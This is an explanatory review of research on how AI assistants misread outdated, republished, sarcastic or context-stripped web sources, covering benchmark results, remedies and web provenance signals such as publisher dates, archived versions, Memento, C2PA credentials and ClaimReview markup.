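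Across 595 pages, the five open-weight models' accuracy was 38 to 51 percentage points lower when the older version's collection date matched the date in the question. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%. The effect was about as large when the models were told not to choose by collection date. It was much smaller when both collection dates were months after the date in the question, so the models were not simply choosing the version with the earliest or latest collection date.

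One newer model, Qwen3.5-35B, lost 30 points from the swap without reasoning and 11 points with it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points in a test on 128 pages. Leading commercial models therefore seem to have largely overcome this weakness, but many developers build assistants on smaller open models.

This mix-up could easily occur in practice, for example if an assistant fetches an old copy of a page today and takes the newer original from yesterday's cache. When Oh and colleagues imitated this case, the open models lost 29 to 40 points. Even showing the same real collection date for both versions lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with leaving the date out, although the drop was statistically clear for only three of the five models. Developers can avoid the problem by showing the model collection dates only when it needs them.

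### Remedies

Hu and colleagues tried three ways of helping models handle the distractors. The first reranked the pages by multiplying relevance by a Gaussian decay with a one-year half-life, and kept the top ten. The second asked the model to decide which pages met every requirement of the question, drop any that were superseded or untrustworthy, and answer from the rest. The third had the model extract a candidate answer and its evidence from each page, then compare the candidates.

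The table gives accuracy with all four kinds of distractor, first with the pages' addresses visible and then with them hidden.

| Method | GPT-5.4-mini, visible | GPT-5.4-mini, hidden | Qwen3.8-27B, visible | Qwen3.8-27B, hidden | GLM-4.7-Flash, visible | GLM-4.7-Flash, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 43.1% | 34.0% | 43.1% | 34.7% | 34.8% | 28.6% |
| Rerank by relevance and age | 40.3% | 33.3% | 36.8% | 37.5% | 30.8% | 33.0% |
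| Judge each page first | 57.6% | 43.1% | 59.0% | 43.1% | 19.8% | 18.9% |
| Compare candidate answers | 35.4% | 34.7% | 42.4% | 35.4% | 31.2% | 21.7% |

Across all settings, including the two milder ones, reranking lowered accuracy in nine of twelve comparisons. The method gives a republished page a better time score than the right page, so it promotes pages it should remove. Ahmed and colleagues had more success with a reranker that combined relevance, recency and signs that one document had replaced another. With accurate dates, it reduced by 4.6 to 10 percentage points the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned. The gain was small without dates, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the list.

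When GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen judged each page before answering, their scores rose by 14 to 16 points with addresses visible and by 8 to 9 points with them hidden. Both models could evidently spot many of the bad pages, but did not do so when the prompt only asked for an answer. Part of the gain may come from the wording, because only the judging prompt mentioned untrustworthy information. Judging the pages first made both models slightly worse when the distractors were merely outdated or off-target, so it mainly helps against false pages.

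GLM did much worse with this method, but this may be because it seems to have given no usable answer to about 60 questions from one collection. Its scores of 19.8% and 18.9% count those questions as wrong, while an appendix leaves them out and gives 41.4% and 36.4% for the same runs. Both pairs of figures fit 24 correct answers. On the other two collections, judging the pages first made little difference to GLM's accuracy.

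With 144 questions, a five-point gap is about seven answers, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The large losses from false pages are more reliable than the ranking of the remedies. The researchers left the largest models out of this part because testing one could cost nearly $900, and companies have since released newer models.

A more promising remedy is to tell the model when a fact stopped being true. For 50 reversals with a known end date, Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old document and question twice, once with the current date set before the change and once with it set after. When the models had only the dates, their answers hardly changed. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 when a sentence gave this information and in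 all 50 when a small table did. The smaller models improved less.

A publication date doesn't show when a guideline stopped being valid, so a model given only dates could not have determined that a guideline was out of date unless its training had covered the change. The researchers still treat the failure with dates alone as a weakness of the models.

### How an assistant should report a conflict

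When sources conflict, an assistant must also decide how much of the disagreement to mention. Cattan and colleagues, at Google and Bar-Ilan University, argue that this depends on why the sources disagree. Their annotators sorted the study's 458 queries into five groups, each calling for a different kind of answer.

| Relationship between the sources | Queries | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
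| They agree | 161 | answer directly, without hedging |
| They give different answers that can all be true | 115 | combine them |
| They give opposing opinions or research findings | 115 | summarise the sides neutrally |
| Some are outdated | 62 | give the current answer, and optionally mention the older ones |
| Some are wrong | 5 | ignore the wrong ones |

One query was about how many people had been on the International Space Station. A poor answer gave a figure of 258 from May 2022 and added that other sources gave more than 260, as if the figures conflicted. A good answer gave 279 as of March 2024, then listed the older figures with their dates, so the reader could see that the number had grown.

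With an ordinary prompt, the models handled the disagreement as recommended in 59% to 68% of their answers. Telling them the correct group raised this by an average of 24 percentage points, and having them guess the group first raised it by 9. The gains were mostly on contested subjects, where guessing first raised Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, from 36% to 73%. On outdated or wrong sources, guessing first raised it from 74% to 76%, and telling it the correct group raised it only to 80%. The remaining errors on outdated information were often needless hedging.

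Newer models are somewhat better at identifying why sources conflict. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right group for 70.0% of 406 queries, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Eleven cheaper classifiers, which output only probabilities for the five groups, scored between 50% and 67%. Publication dates had no measurable effect on the classifiers' choices, so they probably relied on wording such as "by 2022". No system was good at recognising misinformation, though the test included only four examples of it.

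An assistant that confuses the last two groups can present an old claim as current. A republished claim looks like an update, so the assistant may diagnose "outdated information" and prefer the newest page. Checking the text for the date of the fact itself is safer. For example, a page dated 2026 that counts no awards after 2023 isn't enough to establish who holds the record today.

Researchers disagree on how an answer should report a conflict between sources. In an example from *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a memo puts an event on 28 October and a later notice moves it to 29 October. An answer that gives only 28 October scores 0, and one that gives both dates and says the sources conflict scores 1. By the standard of Cattan and colleagues, the second answer is still weak. Because the notice replaced the memo, the answer should give 29 October, perhaps adding that the date has changed. *ConflictRAG*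 (2026) is closer to this standard, since its system puts the latest source first and notes how the fact has changed.

The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) penalise an agent for merging contradictory sources into one conclusion without any qualification, but they do not count a mere difference in detail between sources as a conflict.

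For the football club, a good answer would be that Berg has been the coach since 12 November 2026 and that some sites still list Ruiz, whom the club dismissed two days earlier. Mentioning Ruiz is useful because a user may well see that name on another site. If the assistant had found only two undated pages, each naming a different coach, it should say that they conflict and that it could not establish which is newer. Models may need prompting to give such an answer. When Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as an option for conflicts that the sources could not resolve, most of the models usually picked one of the two claims anyway.

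## Experiments on passages cut off from their tone and surroundings

Even a recent passage by an honest author can mislead a model that receives nothing else from the page. When software splits a page, "he" or "this version" may end up in one passage and the name or number it refers to in another. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) gives the example of a line from a financial filing, "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which identifies neither the company nor the quarter. Forum comments depend even more on their surroundings. A comment may contain only an answer, while the question is in the comment above it and the objection is in the one below.

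### A five-comment thread

Suppose that on 12 November fans discuss Berg's appointment in a thread called "Berg is the new head coach".

| Comment | Replies to | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (opens the thread) | Has the club announced how long the contract is? |
| 2 | 1 | Not yet. What did Ruiz get in 2021? |
| 3 | 2 | He signed for three years, with an option for two more. |
| 4 | 3 | That was the first offer. He turned it down and signed for four. |
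| 5 | 4 | You're right, I mixed them up. (by the author of comment 3) |

A user asks how long the new coach's contract is. Comment 3 looks like the most complete answer, so a search that ranks comments one by one could easily return it alone. The assistant then sees only one name, Berg, in the thread's title, so it will probably answer that Berg signed for three years.

With comment 2 restored, "he" is Ruiz and the contract is the one from 2021. Comment 4 disputes the figure, but the two fans' disagreement is unresolved until comment 5, where the one who made the claim withdraws it. The thread doesn't give the length of Berg's contract, and comment 3 is wrong even about Ruiz's. The date of comment 3 would not have helped, because all five comments are from the same day.

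### Sarcastic passages, true and false

Tone can also disappear, or a model can fail to account for it. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, tested this with a task they call Reading with Intent. They had five language models sarcastically rewrite Wikipedia passages that were matched to factual questions. One set of rewrites kept the facts. For the other, the models first falsified the passage, including any answer to the question, and then made it sarcastic.

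With an ordinary prompt, replacing every passage with a true but sarcastic version changed four models' accuracy only slightly, by between −2.0 and +0.6 points. A mix in which falsified sarcastic passages came just before the correct ones lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 5.9 points.

In *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) then trained a small model to rewrite passages in a neutral tone before the main model read them. The table shows accuracy with and without this step. In both cases, the prompt warned the main model about tone and labelled the passages.

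| Model | All true, sarcastic | All true, neutral | Some falsified, sarcastic | Some falsified, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.7% | 48.2% | 45.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 46.4% | 52.3% | 42.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 42.3% | 43.5% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 48.7% | 48.9% | 44.6% | 44.3% |

Neutral rewriting raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points when the facts in the passages were correct. When some were false, the average change was about a third of a point, which the paper's text reports as a loss but its table shows as a gain. When a search engine chose the mix of passages, the change was 0.07 points.

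The average gain of 2.8 points comes mostly from the two Llama models. Qwen2 72B gained 0.2 points, and in the 2024 paper two Mistral models lost just under one point. Some of the gain may be unrelated to sarcasm, because the same rewriting raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy by 3.1 points on the original Wikipedia passages, which contained no sarcasm.

A neutral rewrite of a sarcastic, false passage is still false, but it lacks the tone that might have alerted the reader. If the models had been using sarcasm as a warning sign, they should have done worse without it. Llama 2 7B did, but the others did not do so consistently.

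These passages only partly resemble real jokes. The falsified ones began as encyclopaedia text with a wrong date or name in it, and a sneering tone does not show a reader which detail is wrong. In the glue-on-pizza comment, the false advice was the joke, and readers could tell from its absurdity that it wasn't serious. Real sarcasm also often means the opposite of what it literally says, while the true passages in these experiments were meant literally. None of the passages had an audience or replies. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better.

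Many jokes have no sarcastic tone to detect. *Sarc7* (2025) tested five models on seven types of sarcasm. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 misclassified a deadpan remark, they most often called it sincere. Four of the five models also most often chose deadpan when they misclassified a sincere remark, so a filter that removed everything a model considered deadpan would also remove some serious advice.

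### Satire with and without the article

*Semantic Web and Creative AI* describes a 2023 test that used headlines alone. ChatGPT recognised 28 of 50 headlines from The Onion as sarcastic and wrongly labelled 7 of 50 serious headlines as sarcastic.

Recent models explain satire well when they have the whole article. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, gave models articles from The Onion and its Australian counterpart, the Betoota Advocate, and asked what each article was satirising and how. On 100 Betoota articles, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.98 out of 5 for its explanations and 4.48 for identifying the target, as scored by another model. Four small open models averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 for identifying the target and often repeated the invented people and events as if they were real.

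The task made it clear that the articles were satirical, so the models did not have to detect this themselves. Gupta and colleagues did not test the harder case of an assistant that retrieves three sentences from the middle of such an article.

### Real forum threads

*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) measured what models lose when they receive separate comments instead of a discussion. People wrote 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 complete threads from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In one thread, a commenter blames the slow adoption of a technical standard on the confusion visible in the thread itself. Models must pick the reply that accepts this point but turns it against the people making it. The correct answer is a one-line joke about overconfidence, which makes no sense without the comment above it.

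The table gives the average accuracy of 18 models. Guessing at random would score 25%.

| What the models received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question without the thread (sample of questions) | 38.0% |
| 20 comments found by ordinary search | 37.2% |
| 50 comments found by ordinary search | 39.0% |
| The largest branches of the thread | 41.1% |
| The whole thread | 43.9% |
| The relevant part, as marked by the question's author | 55.0% |
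| Human readers with the whole thread (sample of questions) | 72.4% |

Retrieving 20 separate comments was about as useful as providing no thread. Those 20 included about 20% of the comments that the question's author had cited as evidence, and retrieving 50 raised this to 31%. These questions are about the discussion itself, so methods that break up a thread are at a disadvantage. Breaking up the thread would do less harm for a question about a fact that one comment states in full.

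Even giving models the whole thread helped only modestly. The median thread was about 73,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and models had trouble both finding the right part and interpreting it. Liu and colleagues examined these two problems separately on 510 of the questions, using Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in the test. It scored 63.1% with the whole thread and 66.7% when told which part mattered. With labels showing how each comment should count towards the answer, it scored 81.4%, and with both kinds of help it scored 98.6%. Its main difficulty was therefore interpreting individual comments. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

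An audit of Reddit's AI search, Reddit Answers, suggests that corrections deep in a thread seldom reach the answer. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions, three times each. Of the comments it cited, 92% replied directly to the opening post, compared with 53% of all comments in the threads. Within a thread, the odds of it citing a comment by the original poster were about half those for a similar comment by someone else. The original poster is often the one who reports whether the advice worked. The audit doesn't show whether Reddit Answers also read comments it didn't cite.

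The answers also left out signs that a claim came from personal experience. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments and 0.06% of the answers written from them. "I took this for a month and felt fine" can easily become a general statement that a supplement is safe, even if the model was given the full comment.

### Accurate passages that mislead

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested passages that are true but can mislead because they concern a different person, place or time from the question. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, such a passage might give the correct figure for 2016. A matching false passage would give the 2016 figure as the one for 2015, so both point to the same wrong answer.

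The researchers gave 959 questions to six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On questions a model had answered correctly without any passage, the true but misplaced passage alone changed the answer to the wrong one 29.3% of the time, and the false passage did so 75.4% of the time.

Adding a passage with the right answer cut the error rate to 0.9% when the other passage was misplaced and to 21.0% when it was false. A misplaced passage doesn't conflict with the added one, since each is true of its own year, but a false passage forces the model to choose between the two.

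These misplaced passages stated which year, place or person they were about, but in a separate check on 200 questions, the models recognised only 62.4% of the passages as outside the question's scope. A passage cut from the middle of a page may have lost the year, which would make the mistake harder to avoid.

There is less evidence on real quotations that are accurate but misleading. *RCMN*, a 2026 study of misleading public messages, found that models were less reliable at explaining how a message misled when the cause was omitted information or displaced context. *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) reports that models explained the deeper meaning of a quotation poorly when given it alone and better with added context. That paper is about choosing apt quotations for writers, though, so it does not measure how often an assistant quotes a politician in a way that changes the meaning.

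### Ways to put context back

A sentence taken out of context can be rewritten to make sense alone while keeping its meaning. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) defined this task in *Decontextualization* and trained models to do it on Wikipedia text. They describe their evidence that this helps readers and other software as preliminary. Their method needed many annotated examples, while *Get the gist?* (2023) gives a language model a few examples in its prompt.

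Rewritten this way, comment 3 becomes "Ruiz signed for three years in 2021, with an option for two more." An assistant would no longer apply it to Berg. But the sentence is still false, and it now looks like a line from a reference work. Rewriting restores only what the author meant, so it doesn't add corrections made by other people.

Anthropic's contextual retrieval adds a short description before each passage and leaves the passage itself unchanged. A language model reads the whole document and writes 50 to 100 tokens explaining where the passage fits, such as by naming the company and quarter in the example about revenue. The search index then covers both the description and the passage.

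Anthropic tested this on software code, fiction and scientific papers, measuring how often the relevant material was missing from the top 20 passages.

| Method | Relevant material missed |
|---|---|
| Plain passages | 5.7% |
| Descriptions added for search by meaning | 3.7% |
| Descriptions added for keyword search as well | 2.9% |
| The same, with a reranker | 1.9% |

Anthropic's headline figure of a 67% reduction comes from the last row. The reranker might have improved the results for plain passages too, so a reduction of at most 49% can be attributed to the descriptions with certainty. The test measured whether the search found the passage, not whether the model understood it.

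The description has to be specific to the passage. One that only placed comment 3 in a thread about Berg's appointment would encourage the wrong reading. Anthropic tried adding general summaries of the document and saw very limited gains. Anthropic prompts for context that will help the search, so a description might well leave out that the commenter later withdrew the claim in comment 3. It would certainly be missing if the software wrote the description before comment 5 appeared.

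Anthropic put the one-time cost of writing a description for each passage at $1.02 per million tokens of documents, assuming documents of 8,000 tokens. The model has to process the whole document for every passage, though it can reuse a stored copy. The median thread in *LongSocialBench* is about nine times as long as Anthropic's example documents, so the model would have to process about nine times as much text for each description.

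A third method, late chunking, converts a whole document into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, before splitting it into passages. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on legal search, explains that ordinary systems split the document first and convert each passage separately. With late chunking, the numbers for "he" in comment 3 can reflect the mention of Ruiz in comment 2. The method needs no extra training, according to *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025).

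*Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) reports that late chunking improved search rankings by 1.9% on a collection of scientific claims, 1.34% on COVID-19 research and 6.52% on NFCorpus, a medical collection. The models it describes handle up to 8,192 tokens at once, far fewer than a long thread contains. The added context affects only the search, so the assistant still receives the text of comment 3 without an explanation of who "he" is.

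Of these repairs, only returning the surrounding thread reliably includes any objection. The test by Liu and colleagues suggests a gain of roughly five to seven points from using the whole thread instead of separate comments. Their result for branches understates what a good system could do, because the software picked the largest branches regardless of the question.

Some systems already look at the replies. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a model that writes fact-checking notes for posts on X. The model is instructed to look for signs that the account is a parody, then fetch the thread and top comments to see whether other people are treating the post as a joke.

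### Discounting a passage or fetching the rest

A thread the assistant hasn't seen could count for or against a comment, so its absence is not in itself evidence that the comment is wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 comments on a forum are sound, and the other 10 are jokes or mistakes that the replies expose. An assistant that sees the comments without their threads should give each a 90% chance of being sound, unless it has reason to think detached comments are worse than average. Copies on other sites may be worse, since people are more likely to repost a joke than a dull piece of advice.

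A discount lowers the weight of all 100 comments equally, so it cannot separate the 10 bad ones from the 90 good ones. The assistant can try to separate them by opening the threads. Suppose it identifies 7 of the 10 bad comments and wrongly rejects 5 of the 90 good ones. It keeps 88 comments, of which 85, or 97%, are sound, up from 90%. These numbers are invented, and the results on forum threads suggest that older models would have made more mistakes than this.

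The experiments by Wang and colleagues also support fetching. Supplying the right passage, with no added instruction, nearly eliminated the errors from misplaced passages. Telling the models to use only passages that applied to the question, and otherwise to answer that they had insufficient information, roughly halved those errors, but mainly because the models declined to answer much more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy when the right passage was present.

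Fetching the surrounding comments requires an extra request and adds text to read, whereas giving the passage less weight takes almost no extra work. But the assistant seldom needs the whole thread. The Hacker News threads in *LongSocialBench* average roughly 90 tokens per comment, so a parent and two replies would add fewer than 300 tokens, compared with 73,000 for the median thread. Software can identify these comments from the forum's markup.

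Fetching only the direct replies may not be enough. In the thread about Berg, this would return comment 4 but miss comment 5, in which the author concedes. A better rule is to fetch the chain of comments above the retrieved one, the replies below it, and anything its author wrote later in the thread. Reading these would not have exposed the planted comments in the Cornell Tech experiments, because nobody in those simulated threads had contradicted them.

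An assistant doesn't need to fetch the rest of a thread when a comment is complete in itself and easy to check elsewhere. It should fetch the rest when the comment contains a "he" or "this" with nothing to refer to, answers a question that is missing, or gives advice that could hurt someone. If the thread is gone or the tool cannot open it, the assistant can look for another source that supports the claim. If it finds none, it can reasonably give the comment less weight. If it still uses the comment, it should tell the user that the claim comes from a single forum post whose replies it could not read.

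## Proposed signals of date, origin and later correction

An assistant needs a link to fetch the thread around a forum comment, and a machine-readable date or notice to check a page's age or look up a correction. The web already has many such provenance signals. Engineers designed several for other purposes, such as saving bandwidth, and companies' statements about using them mostly concern ordinary search.

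### Dates set by the publisher

A publisher can state a page's dates in its code with `datePublished` and `dateModified`, two fields from schema.org, a vocabulary that search companies created for describing pages to software. Google considers both fields when it estimates a byline date, and asks publishers to make them match the dates that readers see. Comparing the coded and visible dates catches careless mistakes, but a publisher who wants an old article to look new can change both. `dateModified` may also be missing. Google's *Article (Article, NewsArticle, BlogPosting) structured data* only recommends the field, and Google's testing tool gives no warning when a page lacks it.

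Some of Google's advice could make the valid time of a fact harder to find. If Google picks the wrong date for a page, it suggests that the publisher consider removing some or all of the other dates. On a page about Berg, those dates might include 12 November, the day of the appointment. Google offers separate markup for event dates, but it is optional.

A web server can send another date, `Last-Modified`, with a page, mainly for caching. Software that already has a copy can ask the server to send the page only if it has changed, which according to IETF's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* is the most efficient way to update a cache. WebPlatform's *Last-Modified* defines the date as the time when the server "believes" the page last changed. According to an early web standard reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, this may be the date of a file, a database record, or the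 newest part of a page. A new sidebar advertisement could therefore give an article from 2009 today's date. Google has said its crawlers can use the header to avoid downloading unchanged pages, a use in which such mistakes do little harm.

A sitemap is a file that lists a site's pages for search engines, and its `lastmod` field gives the date each page last changed. In 2023, Bing's *The Importance of Setting the "lastmod" Tag in Your Sitemap* reported that Bing knew of a sitemap for 58% of the websites in its index. Of those sitemaps, 84% had the field, and 79% of these had correct dates. If the errors are spread evenly across sites, about 38% of sites in the index supplied correct dates. The most common mistake was to enter the date the sitemap was generated, which makes every page look new.

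Bing may ignore dates that are always the current day's. Google uses the field only if it is consistently and verifiably accurate, according to its *Build and submit a sitemap*. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google's Gary Illyes said the company trusts either all of a site's dates or none of them. A site that falsifies some dates therefore risks having Google ignore the dates for all its pages.

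According to Bing's *Keeping Content Discoverable with Sitemaps in AI Powered Search*, `lastmod` helps Bing decide which pages to crawl again, and freshness signals affect how quickly updates reach AI answers. This use is sensible because an unnecessary crawl uses few resources. If the football club's sitemap showed that its staff page had changed, Bing could replace a copy from 8 November that still named Ruiz.

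The league directory's entry on the club shows how little these dates may reveal about one line of a page. Suppose that on 5 December software finds the following:

| Signal | Date | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| `dateModified` | 4 December 2026 | An editor corrected the stadium's capacity |
| `Last-Modified` | 5 December 2026 | The page has a new advertisement |
| Sitemap `lastmod` | 5 December 2026 | Software rebuilt the sitemap overnight |
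| First archived copy | 20 June 2015 | A crawler found the page |
| First archived copy naming Ruiz | 2 August 2021 | A crawler returned after Ruiz's appointment |

The first three dates make the entry look new. The last shows that the line about Ruiz is more than five years old. An assistant can find that date only by comparing archived copies, which takes longer than reading a field.

### Archived copies and numbered versions

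The archive sets the date of an archived copy and the publisher can't change it, so these copies help reveal old claims with new dates. If an article dated this week has an archived copy from 2023 with the same text, the new date is misleading. A page may be much older than its first archived copy, though, because a crawler can take years to find it.

However, archives usually look pages up by address, so the check will miss text that a site has moved to a new address unless the assistant also searches for the wording. If a publisher blocks archives, there may be no copy to compare.

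In September 2024, Google began linking to the Wayback Machine from a panel that gives background on each search result. The links help readers who open the panel, but Google did not present them as a ranking signal. The urlhealth tool uses archived copies only to check whether a dead URL once worked.

Wikipedia numbers every saved version of an article. A link with that number leads to the version the assistant read, even if editors later change the article. The software assigns the numbers, so editors can't rewrite an old version, although administrators can hide one. An old version may look slightly different than it did originally, because Wikipedia displays shared templates with their current contents.

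The Memento protocol offers something similar for the rest of the web. It lets software ask for a page as it stood on a particular date. Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson (2013), in *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States*, describe the exchange, which would work like this for the club's staff page:

1. The assistant requests the page with the header `Accept-Datetime: Thu, 01 Oct 2026 12:00:00 GMT`.
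2. The club's server replies with the address of a TimeGate, a service that has a record of the page's past versions.
3. The assistant sends the same date to the TimeGate, which redirects it to the version that fits best, called a memento.
4. The memento arrives with its own date in a `Memento-Datetime` header and a link to the original page.

Another part of the protocol, the TimeMap, lists all the versions a server has on record. If the version from 8 November names Ruiz and the next one, from 14 November, names Berg, the club changed the page between those dates.

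If the club's site has no TimeGate, the assistant can directly query an archive that supports Memento, such as the Wayback Machine. A site that keeps its own old versions can also adopt only part of Memento. According to the protocol's guidance for such sites, adding just the headers and links "can go a long way".

Each TimeGate chooses the best version by its own rules, so an assistant must check the date of the memento it receives. Two archives may also have different copies from the same moment, for example because the site showed them different text. Van de Sompel and colleagues treat the honesty of archives as outside the protocol's scope. An archive that sends a `Memento-Datetime` header promises that the version will not change, but the protocol has no way to enforce this. No large AI company appears to have announced that its assistant uses Memento.

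### Links to the original and to the thread

A canonical link is a line in a page's code that gives the address of the main version. A news portal that republishes a newspaper's article can use one to point to the newspaper's page. An assistant that followed the link could cite the original, check it for corrections, and count all the copies as one source.

The site that hosts the copy sets the canonical link, so an unauthorised copy may well name itself as the original. A dishonest site could also name a different article from a respected newspaper, and an assistant would notice only by comparing the texts. Google generally shows canonical addresses in its results but treats the link as a hint. It has advised publishers who syndicate articles to have their partners keep the copies out of search, because a partner's page often differs too much from the original for the link to work well.

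Forums can describe their threads with the schema.org type `DiscussionForumPosting`, which Google began to support in November 2023. This markup can give the author, date and text of the opening post and each reply, along with vote counts. It can also mark a post as deleted when the forum keeps its place in the thread. An assistant that had found the comment about a three-year contract could use the markup to find the earlier question about Ruiz and the later withdrawal.

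The forum's software supplies the markup, so ordinary users cannot forge it, but the owner of a fake forum can invent both the comments and the votes. A comment loses its markup when somebody copies it to another site, and a forum may mark up only the replies on the first page of a long thread. Google introduced the markup to show forum posts in search results, and its language models may not receive the replies.

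A link can also lead to an exact passage. Anyone can add `#:~:text=` and a few words from the page to its address, without the publisher's cooperation, and browsers that support this will scroll to those words and highlight them. Google has used such links for the short extracts above its search results since 2020. If the words are no longer on the page, the browser opens it without a highlight, which hints to the reader that the page has changed. But these links can also make context collapse worse, because they take the reader past the headline, the date and everything else above the passage.

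### Signed credentials and text

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard for them. Its steering committee includes Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) presents the credentials as a way to find out where a file came from and whether key information about it has been altered.

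The software that makes or edits a file writes statements about it, such as when it was made and with what tool. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and signs the record with a secret key. Other software can check the signature and the hash. The record may include a time-stamp from a trusted service, which C2PA calls "proof of existence". Like an archive's first copy, the time-stamp shows that the file existed by a certain date, but not when it was written.

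The signature belongs to the software or device. A publisher that wants to add its own name needs a second certificate, which IPTC says costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year.

C2PA's early users mostly signed images, but version 2.4 of the standard also covers text. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, from Encypher, a company that sells signing services, lists three methods. A web page can include the C2PA record in its code or link to it in a separate file. Source code and similar formats can hold the record in a comment, and plain text can hold it as a string of invisible characters at the end.

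These methods work poorly for assistants that split pages into passages. If the record is in the page's code, it is lost when software extracts the text. If it is at the end of the page, a passage from the middle doesn't include it. Even a passage that kept the record would fail the check, because the hash was calculated from the complete text. An assistant would have to verify the whole page before splitting it, then store the result with every passage.

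In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that C2PA's invisible characters are valid but used in a way the standard doesn't allow. They accept that the design is unlikely to harm search. But Unicode's experts have long advised against using invisible characters for this kind of information, and Unicode has deprecated or abandoned several earlier schemes. Software that cleans up text before indexing it may well delete the characters.

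Most of the current uses on IPTC's list involve pictures and video. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts, LinkedIn shows credentials attached to images and videos, and TikTok uses credentials to label AI-generated material. IPTC signs the images in its blog posts. The list includes no search engine or assistant that uses credentials to rank web pages, although C2PA says it wants to support decisions by indexers and platforms, among other needs.

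### Records of corrections, retractions and fact checks

Crossref's records can link a notice to the scientific paper it changes and give the type of change, such as a correction, retraction or expression of concern. Publishers submit these notices, and Retraction Watch's staff add retractions that publishers have not reported. Outsiders cannot easily enter a false retraction, so delays and omissions are a bigger problem than forgery. An assistant should record when it looked up a paper, since the tamoxifen study's record showed no notices until the day its journal retracted it.

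News articles have no comparable registry. Schema.org has a `correction` field, but newspapers often just add a sentence at the top or bottom of the article. A new `dateModified` value shows that something changed, but not what changed.

Fact-checkers can add a short piece of code called ClaimReview to an article so that software can recognise it as a fact check and find the claim and the verdict. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) describes ClaimReview as the product of ten years' work by fact-checkers around the world. Fact-checkers have tagged more than 250,000 articles with it, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Anybody can add the code to a page, so a system that reads it also has to judge who did the checking.

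Google used to display these verdicts in its search results. In June 2025 it announced that it would stop, which puzzled the fact-checkers (Poynter, 2025). Google said the change would make the results page cleaner and that people did not use the feature much, according to Search Engine Land's *Google to drop support for several rich result types*. But beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview* notes that Google had told the European Union that people there saw its fact-check snippets 120 million times in the first half of 2024. Google also said the change would not affect how the pages rank.

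The article quoted by beSpacific suggests that search based on language models made the change inevitable, because such systems can read a fact check without labelled fields. However, they have to find the fact check first. The markup helps because it connects a verdict to a particular claim, so software can look up the claim before the assistant repeats it. Fact-checkers can still add the markup, and other companies can still read it. But it covers only claims that somebody thought worth checking, and a directory's entry about a football coach is unlikely to be one of them.

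### A citation with its context

Suppose a user asks how long a contract Ruiz signed in 2021, and the best evidence is the fourth comment in the fans' thread about Berg. The assistant could fairly answer that, according to one fan on a forum, Ruiz signed for four years, and that it found no confirmation from the club. A full citation could have the fields below.

| Field | Entry | Error it could expose |
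|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ruiz's 2021 contract was for four years | The assistant applied the comment to Berg |
| Words relied on | "He turned it down and signed for four." | The source does not support the claim |
| Original address | Permanent link to comment 4 | The assistant cited a copy or invented the address |
| Date of the comment | 12 November 2026, not edited since | The assistant presented an old post as new |
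| Version read | Live page, fetched on 5 December 2026 | The assistant used an outdated cached copy |
| Archived copy | 14 November 2026, same wording | The page has changed, or a dead link only looks invented |
| Thread | Link to comment 1, all five comments read | The assistant missed a joke or misread "he" |
| Correction status | Comment 5 withdraws the rival figure of three years, and no reply disputes four (checked on 5 December 2026) | The assistant used a claim that its author had withdrawn |

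Ordinary software can fill in most of this. The tool that opens the page can record the address and when it fetched the text, and a query to an archive supplies the copy. The model has to write the claim, choose the words it relied on and interpret the replies. The user doesn't need to see every field. A line such as "forum comment, 12 November 2026, replies read" could appear under the answer, and the user could click to see the rest.

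These fields would have made several of the errors described in earlier sections easier to spot. The date of the version Claude read could have explained why the limits it gave for Slack tables differed from those on the page it cited. A link to the original would have taken readers from ResFrac's site to The Onion.

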